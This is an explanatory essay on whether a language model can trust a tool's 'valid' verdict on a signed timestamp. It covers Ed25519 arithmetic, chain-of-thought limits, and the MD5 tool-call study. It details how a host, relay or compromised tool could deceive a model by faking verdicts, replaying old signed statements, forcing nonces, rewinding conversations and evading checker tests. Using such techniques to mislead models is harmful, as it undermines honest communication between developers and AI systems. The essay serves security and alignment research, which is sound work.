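# Where signature checks run when a language model cannot compute cryptography itself

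## What does a signature check involve, and why does a language model pass it to a tool?

A digital signature is a short string of bytes that a signer attaches to a message. Anyone with the signer's public key can use it to check that the signer produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. Browsers, payment systems and software updaters run these checks constantly, and each one takes a computer well under a millisecond. A large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text, is poorly suited to the task. It handles numbers as text, and a signature check requires thousands of exact operations on numbers up to 77 digits long. A model that needs to check a signature therefore calls a separate program and reads the result.

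That answer reaches the model through software that belongs to the *host*. The host is whoever runs the hardware and software on which the model runs, and so decides what text the model reads. The host may also be the *developer*, who trained the model and can change its weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts). Security engineers can make the answer harder to falsify by running the checking program in hardware that reports which code it is running, asking outsiders to audit the program, or sending the same check along separate routes. How much these measures help depends on what the check consists of and how much of it the model could do alone.

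### A model that does not know the date

Suppose a host pauses a model and later restarts it. The weights do not change during the pause and the model has no clock, so nothing inside it records how long the pause lasted. After the restart, the model reads a statement that today is 7 October 2026. The statement carries a time service's signature in a widely used scheme called Ed25519. The service's public key appeared in the model's training data, so the model does not need to get it from the host. The statement also contains a hash of the service's previous statement, which contains a hash of the one before it, and so on. How far should the model believe the date?

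A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, called the digest or hash. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a digest. Changing one bit of the input flips about half the bits of the digest, so a rough calculation of a hash is useless.

In a *hash chain*, each statement contains the hash of the one before it. If somebody changes a statement, its hash no longer matches the value in the next one, so they have to rewrite every later statement too. The chain fixes the order of the statements but doesn't show whether newer ones exist. A signature on an old statement stays valid as long as the signature scheme is sound, so somebody could show the model a genuine statement from 2024, with its genuine chain, and every check would pass. The usual fix is a *nonce*, a fresh random number that the asker puts in the request and the service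 must include in what it signs.

*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) specifies a protocol that lets a device with no estimate of the time get a rough, authenticated one. The device sends a 32-byte nonce. The server gathers requests from many clients into a tree of hashes whose root depends on every request. It signs the root together with a timestamp and a radius, which is its estimate in seconds of how far off the timestamp might be. The client recomputes the hashes from its own request up to the root. If the result matches the signed root and the signature is valid, the server must have signed after the client picked the nonce.

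Roughtime also suits the example because the server's long-term public key, which is the root of trust, should ideally stay the same for as long as the server exists, so a developer could usefully put it into training data. The server uses the long-term key to sign a temporary key with a start and an end date, then uses the temporary key to sign the time. A client that knows only the long-term key therefore has to check two Ed25519 signatures for every answer.

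A response that passes every check can still give the wrong time, because validity shows only that the server signed the timestamp, as Ladd and Dansarie point out. They therefore tell clients to query at least three servers under different operators, and to go through the sequence twice. Each nonce after the first is a hash of the previous server's response and fresh random bytes, so the client builds a hash chain that links the answers of different servers, whereas the chain in the running example links successive statements of a single service. If the times contradict the order in which the chain proves the responses arrived, the client has evidence that at least one server sent a wrong time. The IESG, the steering group of the Internet's main standards body, approved the protocol in March 2026 for publication as "Experimental". Ladd and Dansarie say that operators still need experience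 with maintaining lists of trusted servers and handling reports of misbehaviour.

### The Ed25519 equation

The specification of the signature scheme, known as RFC 8032, comes from Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*. Ed25519 works with points on a curve. A point is a pair of whole numbers $(x, y)$ that satisfies

$$-x^2 + y^2 = 1 + d\,x^2y^2,$$

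where $d$ is a fixed constant and all arithmetic is modulo $p = 2^{255} - 19$: after each operation one keeps only the remainder on division by $p$. A formula combines any two points of the curve into a third, and mathematicians call this operation addition. The notation $[n]X$ means the point $X$ added to itself $n$ times. Everybody uses the same starting point $B$. Its multiples repeat after $L$ additions, where $L$ is a prime slightly larger than $2^{252}$.

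A *key pair* consists of a secret number $s$ and the public key $A = [s]B$. Computing $A$ from $s$ is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to recover $s$ from $A$. Josefsson and Liusvaara put the strength of the scheme at about 128 bits, which means an attack would take on the order of $2^{128}$ operations, though a large enough quantum computer would break it.

To sign a message $M$, the signer hashes $M$ together with part of the private key to get a one-off secret number $r$, and computes the point $R = [r]B$. The signer then computes

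$$k = \text{SHA-512}(R, A, M) \bmod L, \qquad S = (r + k s) \bmod L.$$

SHA-512 is a standard hash function with a 64-byte digest. The signature is the pair $R$ and $S$, also 64 bytes in all.

The checker has $R$, $S$, $A$ and $M$ but neither of the secrets $r$ and $s$. It computes $k$ from the same hash and tests whether

$$[S]B = R + [k]A.$$

A genuine signature passes because $S = r + ks$, so $[S]B = [r]B + [k][s]B = R + [k]A$. If anyone has altered a digit of the date, the hash gives a different $k$ and the two sides no longer match. Josefsson and Liusvaara's main form of the test multiplies both sides by 8, but they also permit the shorter form without this multiplication. This is one reason why one correct-looking library can accept a specially made signature that another rejects.

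SHA-512 splits its input into blocks of 128 bytes and puts each block through 80 rounds of shifting, mixing and adding 64-bit words. The values $R$ and $A$ take up 64 bytes and the required padding at least 17, so a message longer than 47 bytes needs a second block. The message in the running example contains a date and the 64-byte hash of an earlier statement, so hashing it takes two blocks and 160 rounds.

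The curve arithmetic takes far more computation. With the formulas in RFC 8032, doubling a point takes 8 multiplications modulo $p$ and adding two different points takes 9. A program can compute $[S]B - [k]A$ in one pass and compare the result with $R$. It reads the binary digits of $S$ and $k$ side by side, about 253 of each, and doubles a running total once per digit, which takes roughly 250 doublings, or 2,000 multiplications. If it handles the digits five at a time, using a small table of precomputed multiples, it also adds about 50 points for each of $S$ and $k$. Those additions take another 900 multiplications, bringing the total close to 3,000. Unpacking $R$ and $A$ from their 32-byte form adds around 250 multiplications each, because each needs a square root modulo $p$. The unoptimized example Python program in RFC 8032 performs nearly 7,000 multiplications by the same count.

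Each of these multiplications involves two numbers of up to 77 decimal digits. Multiplying two 77-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 77 × 77 = 5,929 single-digit products, not counting additions, so 3,000 multiplications take about 18 million.

### What a model can compute in its own text

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, or short runs of digits. Its *context* is the text it reads before producing the next token, including instructions, messages and tool output. In one *forward pass*, the context goes through the network's layers once to produce a single token. The developer fixes the number of layers when designing the network, typically between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many a pass can do in sequence. In an Ed25519 check, each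 of the roughly 250 doublings needs the result of the one before.

A model can get around this limit by writing intermediate results as tokens, in a *chain of thought*, and reading them back in later passes. The length of a calculation then no longer depends on the number of layers. A *tool call* moves the calculation out of the model. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the host's software recognises it, runs the program and places the output in the context. A program that checks signatures or hash chains is a *verifier*, and its answer, as it appears in the model's context, is the *verdict*.

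Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how written steps expand the range of problems a transformer can solve as its input grows longer. Transformers are the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if it may grow wider with the input. If the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can also simulate any finite-state machine, which most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, lies outside TC⁰. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including signature checks.

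The constructions behind those positive results use an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer picks out earlier tokens) and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) covers transformers closer to deployed models, with standard attention and coarsely rounded numbers. It shows that they can still imitate any Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, and that the number of tokens they write grows only in proportion to the machine's steps plus the length of the input. However, the depth and width of the network have to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps.

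The theory's negative bounds describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but an Ed25519 check on a short statement has a fixed size: 32 bytes of key, 64 of signature, and perhaps a hundred of message. For any problem of fixed size, some network of fixed depth can solve it, if only because an absurdly large one could store a table of all the answers. Nobody has proved that a realistic network cannot do the check in one pass. The blog post *Implementing an SHA transformer by hand* even sets the weights of ordinary transformer layers by hand to perform some of the steps, shifting a row of bits or taking the bitwise AND of two rows. The SHA-2 family of hash functions, which includes SHA-512, is built from such operations.

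As Brösamle and Eckstein themselves stress, a proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training would find them, and ordinary training text does little to make a model good at multiplying 77-digit numbers modulo $2^{255} - 19$. The obstacle is therefore practical, and researchers have to measure it.

### MD5 through 196 tool calls

The nearest measurement is of a smaller task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the language model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, an older hash function that cryptographers no longer trust for signatures. MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers as its running state and changes them over 64 rounds. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model in 2025. It has about 117 billion parameters and uses about 5.5 billion of them for each token.

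Pai and Xian gave the model seven tools, all exact programs, that did the arithmetic for it. They padded the message, looked up the constants for each round, computed the round function, did the mixing and the final addition, and wrote out the digest. The model had to call the tools in the right order, copy the four numbers correctly from each answer into the next request, and swap the numbers' places at the end of each round. One hash takes 196 calls: two to set up, three for each of the 64 rounds, and two to finish. The inputs were short strings whose hashes the model could not have memorised, and Pai and Xian used an exact reference program to find the first call where a run went wrong.

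Pai and Xian logged 105 sessions with one hosting provider, Fireworks. Of these, 34 ended with a digest, and 21 of those digests (62%) were correct. The other 71 sessions produced no digest, but some were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the model's reliability lies between 20% (21 of 105) and 62%. With a second provider, Groq, two runs finished and both were wrong. The abstract reports success "on a majority of completed runs", which is accurate but leaves out most of the sessions. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional. They work for LeanMCP, which sells tools for AI agents and stands to gain if customers believe that a model can manage long sequences of tool calls.

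The failures were bookkeeping errors. Most often the model put the four numbers back in the wrong order at the end of a round, or it skipped or repeated a call. In seven long runs it jumped from round 39 to round 48, and all seven failed. The way the provider served the model mattered even more. With the same weights and prompt, runs failed within the first 12 to 24 calls when the serving software dropped the model's earlier reasoning from its context. The host decides whether to keep that reasoning.

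In a second version of the experiment, Pai and Xian replaced the exact tools with another copy of gpt-oss-120b, which answered each request three times and returned the majority answer. This version tests more directly whether models can do cryptographic arithmetic, but the paper gives less evidence for it. Pai and Xian report that the second model got most operations right. Its typical mistake was to add correctly and then subtract the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$, and voting removed most of these errors. They say that the two models together compute the hash from scratch, but they don't report how many full runs were correct. They also found that correcting every arithmetic error did not fix a run in which the first model had miscopied a number, so for MD5 the copying was harder than the arithmetic. I would not assume the same is true of Ed25519, where the numbers have eight times as many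 bits and the operation is multiplication.

### How accurate each step has to be

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of getting all $n$ steps right is $p^n$. Pai and Xian use this calculation to show why their task is hard. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 196 steps right is $0.99^{196}$, or about 14%. The 21 correct digests out of 34 correspond to about 99.75% accuracy per step, or roughly one mistake in 400 steps.

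If each of the 3,000 multiplications in an Ed25519 check counts as one step, even odds of a correct result require $p^{3000} = 0.5$, where $p$ is the chance of getting a step right. That gives $p \approx 0.99977$, or one mistake in about 4,300 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of no mistake in 196 steps | Chance of no mistake in 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | about 1 in 12 trillion |
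| 99.75% | 61% | about 1 in 1,800 |
| 99.977% | 96% | 50% |
| 99.9997% | 99.9% | 99% |

A 50% chance of success is of little use in a security check. The success rate in the last row is closer to what is needed, and it allows one mistake in about 300,000 multiplications.

The formula is crude. It is too pessimistic in treating mistakes as independent and final, because the second model in the MD5 experiment often found and corrected its own mistakes by comparing the sizes of numbers. But it also counts a whole multiplication as one step, which is too optimistic, because the 99.75% comes from copying 32-bit numbers, and that is far easier than multiplying two 77-digit ones. gpt-oss-120b is also small by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes. It would still have to write out nearly 700,000 digits for the factors and results of 3,000 multiplications,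 plus the working.

If the model gets a digit wrong while calculating, the two sides of the equation will almost certainly differ, so it would reject a good signature and would hardly ever accept a forged one. That protection disappears if the model stops calculating and guesses. In the MD5 experiment the model couldn't copy the correct digest because it never saw it, but in a signature check the target value $R$ is in the context as part of the signature, and a model that has lost its place can simply write that the two sides match.

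Calling a verifier avoids all of this and uses only a few dozen tokens. In the running example, the model passes the tool the statement, the signature and the public key it memorized during training. The host's software then adds the word "valid" to the model's context.

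## Whom does the model trust when a tool answers "valid"?

When a tool answers "valid", that verdict depends on everything in its *verification path*, from the signed message through the verifier to the model's context. In security engineering, the *trusted computing base* is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a conclusion to be safe. When a phone checks the signature on a software update, most of that set is inside the phone, but when a language model calls a tool to check a signature, nearly all of it is outside the model, and much of it belongs to the host.

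### From the signed message to the context

The *serving software* runs the model and assembles its context. It passes the model's tool call to the verifier, which is often on another machine, and adds the answer to the context. Any of these steps can go wrong.

| Step | Who controls it | How the model could end up with a misleading "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Signed message | Whoever presents it | An old but genuine statement takes the place of a current one |
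| Public key | The developer if the model learned it in training, otherwise whoever supplies it in the context | The key is the attacker's own, and the attacker has signed a false date with it |
| Verifier code | The tool's author and whoever installs it | The program skips the equation and always answers "valid" |
| Operating system | Whoever administers the machine | It loads a different program, or changes the result in memory |
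| Network | Any intermediary that can decrypt the traffic | Somebody replaces "invalid" with "valid" on the way back |
| Serving software | The host | It writes "valid" without calling a verifier |
| Context | The host | The host inserts the record of a check that never took place |

An old statement or an attacker's key misleads the model even though the verifier calculates correctly. In the other cases, someone falsifies the calculation or its result.

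Encryption protects a network connection only between its two ends. Many applications reach a model through a router or relay, an intermediary that offers several companies' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a router ends the application's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the model's provider. The application cannot tell whether the response it receives is exactly what the provider sent. If the application runs the verifier itself and sends the verdict to the model, the router can also read and change the verdict on the way.

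Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. The relays may have added text to the model's input or only counted tokens differently. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which, because a customer doesn't see what a relay sends on. They also screened 3,332 responses for harmful insertions and confirmed none, though their harmless, standalone requests might not have triggered an attack.

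Some intermediaries do attack. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues, who found 9 that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that abused login credentials passing through them. A malicious tool call harms the user's machine without deceiving the model, but a router that can insert a tool call into a response can also rewrite a tool's answer in a request.

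*AEX* (2026), which proposes a way to record where a model service's output came from, lists further components closer to the model, including gateways, logging programs and middleware that adds default settings or policy text. Adding text to a request is therefore a normal function of these systems. To enter the context, every verdict must pass through the same part of the serving software, the *shared final step*. This software also writes the markers that label a passage as a tool's output, and the network receives both the markers and the verdict as tokens like any others.

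### Where the public key comes from

If the model finds the public key in its context, it depends on whoever put the key there. A dishonest host can easily generate a key pair, sign a false date, and show the model the signed statement with the matching public key, and any honest verifier would answer "valid".

A developer can close this gap by putting the key into the training data, as in the running example. A model that has memorised the key's 64 hexadecimal digits can compare them one by one with a key that somebody offers in the context, which takes careful copying but no arithmetic. If it misremembers a digit, it will reject genuine statements, which is inconvenient but doesn't help a forger. It is worse if the model learned the wrong key, for instance because an outsider published it on web pages that the developer later collected as training data.

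Even if a model has memorised the correct key, it has to send the key as text in a tool call. The host can replace the key before it reaches the verifier, or ignore it and write the answer itself.

### Who picks the nonce

A nonce protects against old answers only if the attacker can't choose or predict it. For each token, the network computes a probability for every possible continuation, and the serving software draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. The host supplies the random numbers for this draw, so it controls the randomness in any number the model "picks".

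Suppose the host sent the time service a 32-byte nonce in 2024 and kept the signed answer. After the restart in 2026, the host forces the model's sampling to produce the same nonce, token by token, although the odds of that happening by chance are negligible. The model sees that it asked for a fresh signature on this nonce and that the reply contains the nonce. The signature is genuine, the hashes match, and an honest verifier confirms all of it, but the date is two years old.

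The host can get the same result by *rewinding*, because it stores the context that serves as the model's memory of a conversation. It can save a copy of the context just before the model picks its nonce, then let the model continue and obtain a genuine answer from the service. Months later, it restores the copy and repeats the run with the same random numbers. The model picks the same nonce and gets the same answer, and nothing in its context shows that this has happened before.

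Rewinding also allows trial and error. Suppose a model would detect a false answer nine times out of ten. A host that can restore the conversation and try 20 differently worded false answers has about an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of getting at least one accepted, if the attempts are independent. It then keeps the successful run and discards the rest.

An honest time service doesn't sign future dates, so replaying a statement with a genuine signature can make the model think the date is earlier than it really is, but never later. If the model could trust the key and the verdict, it would at least know that the signed date had already come. An attacker would need a false verdict, a false key or a dishonest time service to make the model believe the date is later than it is.

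A model could detect a rewound conversation if it had its own counter or secret, but it has nowhere to keep one. A user of the forum LessWrong raised a version of this problem in *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with*. He was building a store of notes that an AI system would write for its later sessions, and he worried that the system couldn't rely on them because he could edit them. Signatures would help only if he didn't hold the signing key, so the system would have to keep a key across sessions somewhere he couldn't extract it.

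Companies that serve models use signatures to protect conversations from tampering by customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its interface can recognise them when a customer's application sends them back in a later request. Google does the same for Gemini 3 and rejects requests that lack a required signature. Customers cannot read these blocks, but the blocks may influence how the model processes later input, as the blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* notes. Signing prevents customers from passing off invented reasoning as the model's. But the company both signs and checks the blocks outside the model, so the model gains no protection against the company. A customer could also send back an earlier stage of the conversation with its signatures intact, unless the company tracks which turn came last.

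### Four adversaries

How much a verdict is worth depends on who might be lying. Four kinds of adversary cover the cases that matter here.

**An outsider who only writes messages** may be a user who pastes a signed statement into a chat, or the author of a web page that the model reads. Signature schemes were designed for this adversary, who doesn't have the time service's private key and can't reach the verifier. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, tested a defence that uses signatures. An application signs each segment of a prompt together with a label that marks it as trusted or untrusted, using the family of schemes to which Ed25519 belongs. A gateway outside the model checks the signatures and rejects the prompt if one is wrong. Attacks hidden in the text succeeded in 260 of 300 trials without the defence and in none of 300 with it, using models that Peh had instructed in the prompt to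 respect the labels. None in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and Peh tried only two types of attack. More important here, he assumes that the gateway works correctly, that nobody has compromised the application or the model provider's interface, and that the private keys are safe.

A **third-party verification tool may be compromised** because its supplier has been hacked or is dishonest. The tool can then return any verdict but controls nothing else in the context, so an honest host could catch a false verdict by running the check again elsewhere. A relay that rewrites whole requests is more dangerous and has nearly as much power as a host.

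A **dishonest host** decides everything the model reads, supplies the random numbers and runs the network. It might be a thief with a copy of the weights, or a respectable company running a safety test, since companies regularly put models into invented situations to see how they behave. "Dishonest" here means that the host tells the model false things, whatever its reasons.

An adversarial developer who also controls the weights can train a false public key into the model, or train the model to accept every verdict. A host that runs an open-weight model can do the same to its copy by retraining it.

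### Why the verdict's text cannot expose a dishonest host

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $c$ for its context and $\rho$ for the random numbers used in sampling. The argument has three premises.

1. The model's output depends only on these three things, so $y = f(\theta, c, \rho)$. The model has no clock and no view of the machine it runs on. If it has a camera or a web browser, what these deliver becomes part of $c$.
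2. A dishonest host sets $c$ and $\rho$.
3. The host can reproduce the transcript of an honest check without doing the check. Its own software writes the tool answers, so it knows their format exactly, and the verdict is a single word.

The host can therefore give the network the same verdict, in the same words and the same place, whether or not a check ran. When $\theta$, $c$ and $\rho$ are the same, so is $y$. A rule such as "believe the verdict" or "ask for details if the stakes are high" will thus lead to the same behaviour whether the verdict is honest or faked.

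One objection to the third premise is that the two contexts are not strictly identical. The host can copy the verdict, but it can't produce a genuine signature on a false date, so the 64 bytes in the context will differ from those the time service would have written. A model that can't do the curve arithmetic can't detect this difference, because a real signature and 64 random bytes look alike to it. In a replay, even this difference disappears, because the host presents a genuine statement with a genuine signature and a matching nonce. The context can then be byte-for-byte identical to one the model would have read on the day of signing.

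The argument is about the verdict and the transcript around it. It doesn't show that a host can deceive the model consistently throughout a long conversation in which the model asks its own questions.

### Moving the check inside the network

If a developer managed to train a network that verifies Ed25519 signatures in its own layers, the model would not need to trust a tool. The external verifier, its operating system and the connection to it would all drop out of the trusted computing base. This would protect against a compromised tool or a relay that edits verdicts, because a forged statement would fail verification whatever either added to the context.

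Running the check inside the network would not remove the dependence on the host, because the host also runs the network. The layers are multiplications and additions on the host's processors, so the host can change the numbers that represent the result of the check between one layer and the next. Researchers already make such changes when they add *steering vectors*, patterns of numbers that push a network's internal state towards a chosen belief or behaviour. If the network spreads the check over many written steps, the host can alter those steps. A commenter in *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with* makes this point about current models, which carry their reasoning from one forward pass to the next as text that an attacker could fake. Another answer there adds that an AI system can't necessarily trust its hardware or assume that nobody has changed its weights.

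The host can fake a tool's verdict by writing one word, but to change a result inside the network it would need access to the network's calculations and some knowledge of where the result is. Replay would remain as easy as before, because a replayed statement has a genuine signature, which the network would correctly accept.

### What one verdict is worth

A verdict that can't prove anything can still be evidence. Suppose that the model considers the signed date equally likely to be genuine or false. A genuine statement always comes back "valid", and a false one comes back "valid" 10% of the time, for whatever reason. By Bayes' rule, the model's belief after reading "valid" should be

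$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{"valid"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91.$$

A signature scheme stronger than Ed25519 would barely change this result. If the attacker had a one in a trillion chance of forging a signature, which is far more than anybody has against Ed25519, the 10% would become about 10.0000000001%. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which proposes that organisations sign what their AI agents produce, draws the same distinction. Under its main assumptions, if a verifier accepts an altered output, either the cryptography has failed or somebody has compromised the trusted software of the organisation that deployed the agent. A cryptographic failure is so improbable that any realistic doubt concerns the software.

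The belief depends heavily on how often a false statement passes and on how plausible the statement was beforehand.

| Chance that a false statement comes back "valid" | Belief after "valid", starting from 50% | Belief after "valid", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The figure in the first column is the share of *false statements* that come back "valid", which is easy to confuse with the share of hosts that are dishonest. Nobody has measured it for a deployed model, and it depends on who produces the false statements. If outsiders write nine out of ten of them and an honest verifier catches these, while a dishonest host writes the tenth and fakes the verdict, the figure is 10%. All the doubt that remains after a "valid" is then about the host.

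Now suppose the statement arrives in a part of the context that only the host can write to, which is likely when a host restarts a model and tells it the date. Every false statement then comes from the host, which can fake the verdict each time. The figure is close to 100%, and "valid" adds almost nothing, even if only one host in a thousand is dishonest. The model may still have good reason to believe the date, because most hosts tell the truth about it, but it had that reason before it called the verifier.

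A host may also answer "invalid" to a genuine statement to hide the true date. If it does this for 10% of genuine statements, the model's belief that a "valid" statement is genuine falls only from 91% to 90%, but an "invalid" statement still has a 10% chance of being genuine.

### Proposals for talking to models honestly

The problem of the spoofed tool has come up mainly among people who want AI companies to be able to make credible promises to their models. For example, a company might offer a model some benefit in return for evidence that the model's goals differ from those the company intended. The model would have reason to doubt the offer, because companies routinely test models on invented scenarios and control nearly everything the models read.

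In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that a company choose a piece of text, the *honesty string*, and commit to never lying to a model when the string is in its context, except during the first stage of training. The company would filter the string out of customers' inputs so that they can't misuse it. Finnveden also considers a cryptographic alternative, in which the model knows a public key and believes only those who can prove they hold the private key. He knows of no scheme that a model could check in its own forward pass, so it would need a tool. He guesses that protecting the model's tools from tampering is about as easy as filtering out a string, in which case the cryptography adds little.

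This seems right but incomplete. Both methods rely on the company's software to keep outsiders out, and neither protects the model from the company itself. But a signature has an advantage he doesn't discuss. Anyone who sees a leaked honesty string and gets it past the filter can attach it to any lie, whereas someone who sees a signed message still can't sign a different one.

In May 2026, the research organisation Forethought turned the proposal into a sample policy, *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. Under the policy, a company promises not to deceive models with any statement between a pair of tags, except in the first stage of training and in some tests on models that have learned not to rely on the tags. Publishing the tags would give models more evidence that the policy is real, but it would also show outsiders what to imitate. A footnote suggests that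 the company keep the tag string secret and publish its hash. A model that had learned the hash in training could then hash the string in its context and compare the two. Outsiders couldn't recover the string from the hash, and the company couldn't switch to another string later without being noticed.

The difficulty, according to the footnote, is that a model can't easily compute the hash without a tool, and tool calls "could be spoofed" by the company. gpt-oss-120b's mistakes with MD5 suggest that a model would struggle to do the calculation alone. Forethought refers readers to Alek Westover for possible solutions.

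A LessWrong commenter had earlier suggested teaching Claude to check digital signatures in Python. The discussion was about whether Claude might come to trust particular researchers who had kept their promises, and the commenter objected that anybody can type a researcher's name. The commenter conceded that Claude would still have to trust the Python tool's output, but said that output would come from Anthropic. A signature could therefore help Claude guard against impostors by raising a user's credibility to the level of Anthropic's, but no higher.

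### Reasons to expect an honest host

The people who make these proposals acknowledge that a company could cheat, but they give reasons why a model might trust it anyway. One reason is that some deceptions are hard to carry out. If a company announces its policy publicly, people will discuss it online, and those discussions will end up in the training data of later models. Finnveden thinks that future models may be able to tell that such discussions are authentic, and that a company could hardly have faked so many of them. A model could also search the web for the commitments. An attacker could keep pausing the model to write a false page for each query, but Finnveden suspects that this is harder than preparing false documents in advance.

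An answer in *Can AIs be shown their messages aren't tampered with* recommends evidence that takes enormous computing power to produce, such as the chain of blocks behind Bitcoin. A model could assume that its user lacks the computing power to rebuild years of blocks to fake an old timestamp. But current models can't verify any of this, according to the same answer. A model that asks a tool to verify the chain again has only a one-word verdict, which the host can fake without rebuilding any blocks.

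Another reason is that some people within a company may object. Under the draft policy, the company encourages whistleblowing about violations and promises not to retaliate. It must log every known use of the tags, and a compliance officer must review the log and publish a report each quarter. A footnote adds that the company could sign a contract to pay penalties if it breaks the policy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Being honest with AIs* considers such penalties essential because people can take an agreement only so seriously if there is no punishment for breaking it.

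These arguments bear on the probability that the host lies, which matters most in the calculation above. If they lower the chance of a false "valid" from 10% to 1%, belief rises from 91% to 99%. They are strongest when the host is a large, well-known company that runs its own models, has many employees and made its promises in public. They offer little assurance when the weights are stolen or an open-weight model runs on a stranger's server. A model restarted after a pause of unknown length has a further difficulty, because its knowledge of the public record ends with its training data. That record may be good evidence about the company that trained the model, but it doesn't show who is running the model today.

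## Can a model tell when its verifier is lying?

A restarted model that has no information about its current host can test the verifier before relying on it. The tests take a few extra tool calls and catch many faults, but they don't catch a dishonest verifier that detects them. The theory of checking untrusted computers describes stronger methods and the abilities a checker needs to use them.

### Tests a model can run

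In a *known-answer test*, the model submits an input whose correct result it already knows. RFC 8032 gives several worked examples for Ed25519, each with a public key, a message and a valid signature. Many libraries include these examples, so a model has probably seen them often in training. Even the shortest, which has an empty message, requires the model to recall 192 hexadecimal digits, 64 for the key and 128 for the signature. If it gets one wrong, a working verifier returns "invalid" and the model may blame the verifier. A hash is a better test because a broken program can guess a yes-or-no answer half the time but has practically no chance of guessing a 128-digit digest. The model can use the SHA-512 digest of "abc", which appears in standards and textbooks.

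A tool that always returns "valid" will pass a test with a published signature. The model can catch it by changing one character of the signature it wants to check and submitting the altered copy, which a working verifier rejects.

Repeating a query catches intermittent faults. If a tool wrongly answers "valid" in a random 10% of calls, it will do so three times in a row only once in a thousand. But if one tool in ten always gives the wrong answer, repeating the query to the same tool won't reveal the fault.

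The model can also compare the signed date with its training data. If the data describe events of early 2026, it can reject a statement dated 2024 even if the verifier accepts it. A host that replays an old statement must then choose one signed after the training data end. The model can estimate that date only roughly, because people go on writing about any given month for years, so the data contain relatively little about the last few months they cover.

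| Test | What it catches | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Published example | A tool that crashes, miscalculates or always answers "invalid" | A tool that always answers "valid" |
| Altered signature | A tool that always answers "valid" or ignores part of its input | A tool that lies about one particular statement |
| Repeated query | Occasional random errors | Any fault that gives the same answer each time |
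| Comparison with training knowledge | Dates before the model's knowledge ends | Any plausible later date |

The earlier calculation assumed that 10% of false statements come back "valid". If defective tools account for four of those ten percentage points and the tests catch all of them, the model's confidence that a statement is true after a "valid" result rises from 91% to 94%, and the remaining doubt is about deliberate lies.

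A dishonest host sees every query. It can run a genuine verifier on the tests, pass on the correct answers, and return a false "valid" only when the query contains the forged statement. This takes about one extra line of code.

Hiding the statement among decoys doesn't help against a dishonest host either, because the host put the statement into the context and can look for it. Suppose the model submits a forged statement and nine altered copies in random order. All ten are invalid, and a dishonest verifier that can't identify the original has a one in ten chance of approving only that one. A hacked tool set to approve false dates might be in this position if it hasn't been given the statement to expect.

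### Program checkers assume a fixed program

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan founded the theory of *program checkers* in 1989. Let $f$ be the function that somebody wants to compute, $P$ a program that supposedly computes it, and $x$ the input of interest. A checker may call $P$ on as many inputs as it likes and do some calculation of its own. It must meet two conditions, where the user chooses $k$:

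- If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts $P(x)$ with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.
- If $P(x) \neq f(x)$, the checker reports a fault with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

The checker must also need much less time than computing $f$ would take, since otherwise it could ignore $P$ and do the work itself.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld soon added a technique that suits the curve arithmetic in Ed25519. To get $[k]A$, the checker picks a random number $r$ and asks the program for $[k+r]A$ and $[r]A$ in separate calls. It then subtracts:

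$$[k]A = [k+r]A - [r]A.$$

Each query on its own is a random number and reveals nothing about $k$. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, even if $k$ is one of them, the subtraction gives the right answer at least 98% of the time. The checker can estimate the error rate beforehand by testing whether the program's answers for two random inputs add up to its answer for their sum.

A model that used this method for both $[S]B$ and $[k]A$ would have to add or subtract points only three times, including the final comparison with $R$. That takes about 30 multiplications of 77-digit numbers instead of 3,000, plus any the preliminary tests need. A model accurate enough to complete the full check without error half the time would complete those 30 without error about 99% of the time. But the method doesn't help with the hash that produces $k$, because SHA-512 lacks the additive structure it relies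 on.

The method also assumes that $P$ is a fixed program, whose answer to one query doesn't depend on the others. This is reasonable for a broken library, or for a hacked tool that keeps no record of its calls, but a host can keep such a record. It can answer the first query correctly with some point $Q$, then answer the second with $Q$ minus any false result it chooses. When the model subtracts the second answer from the first, it gets that false result.

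### Interactive proofs need private randomness

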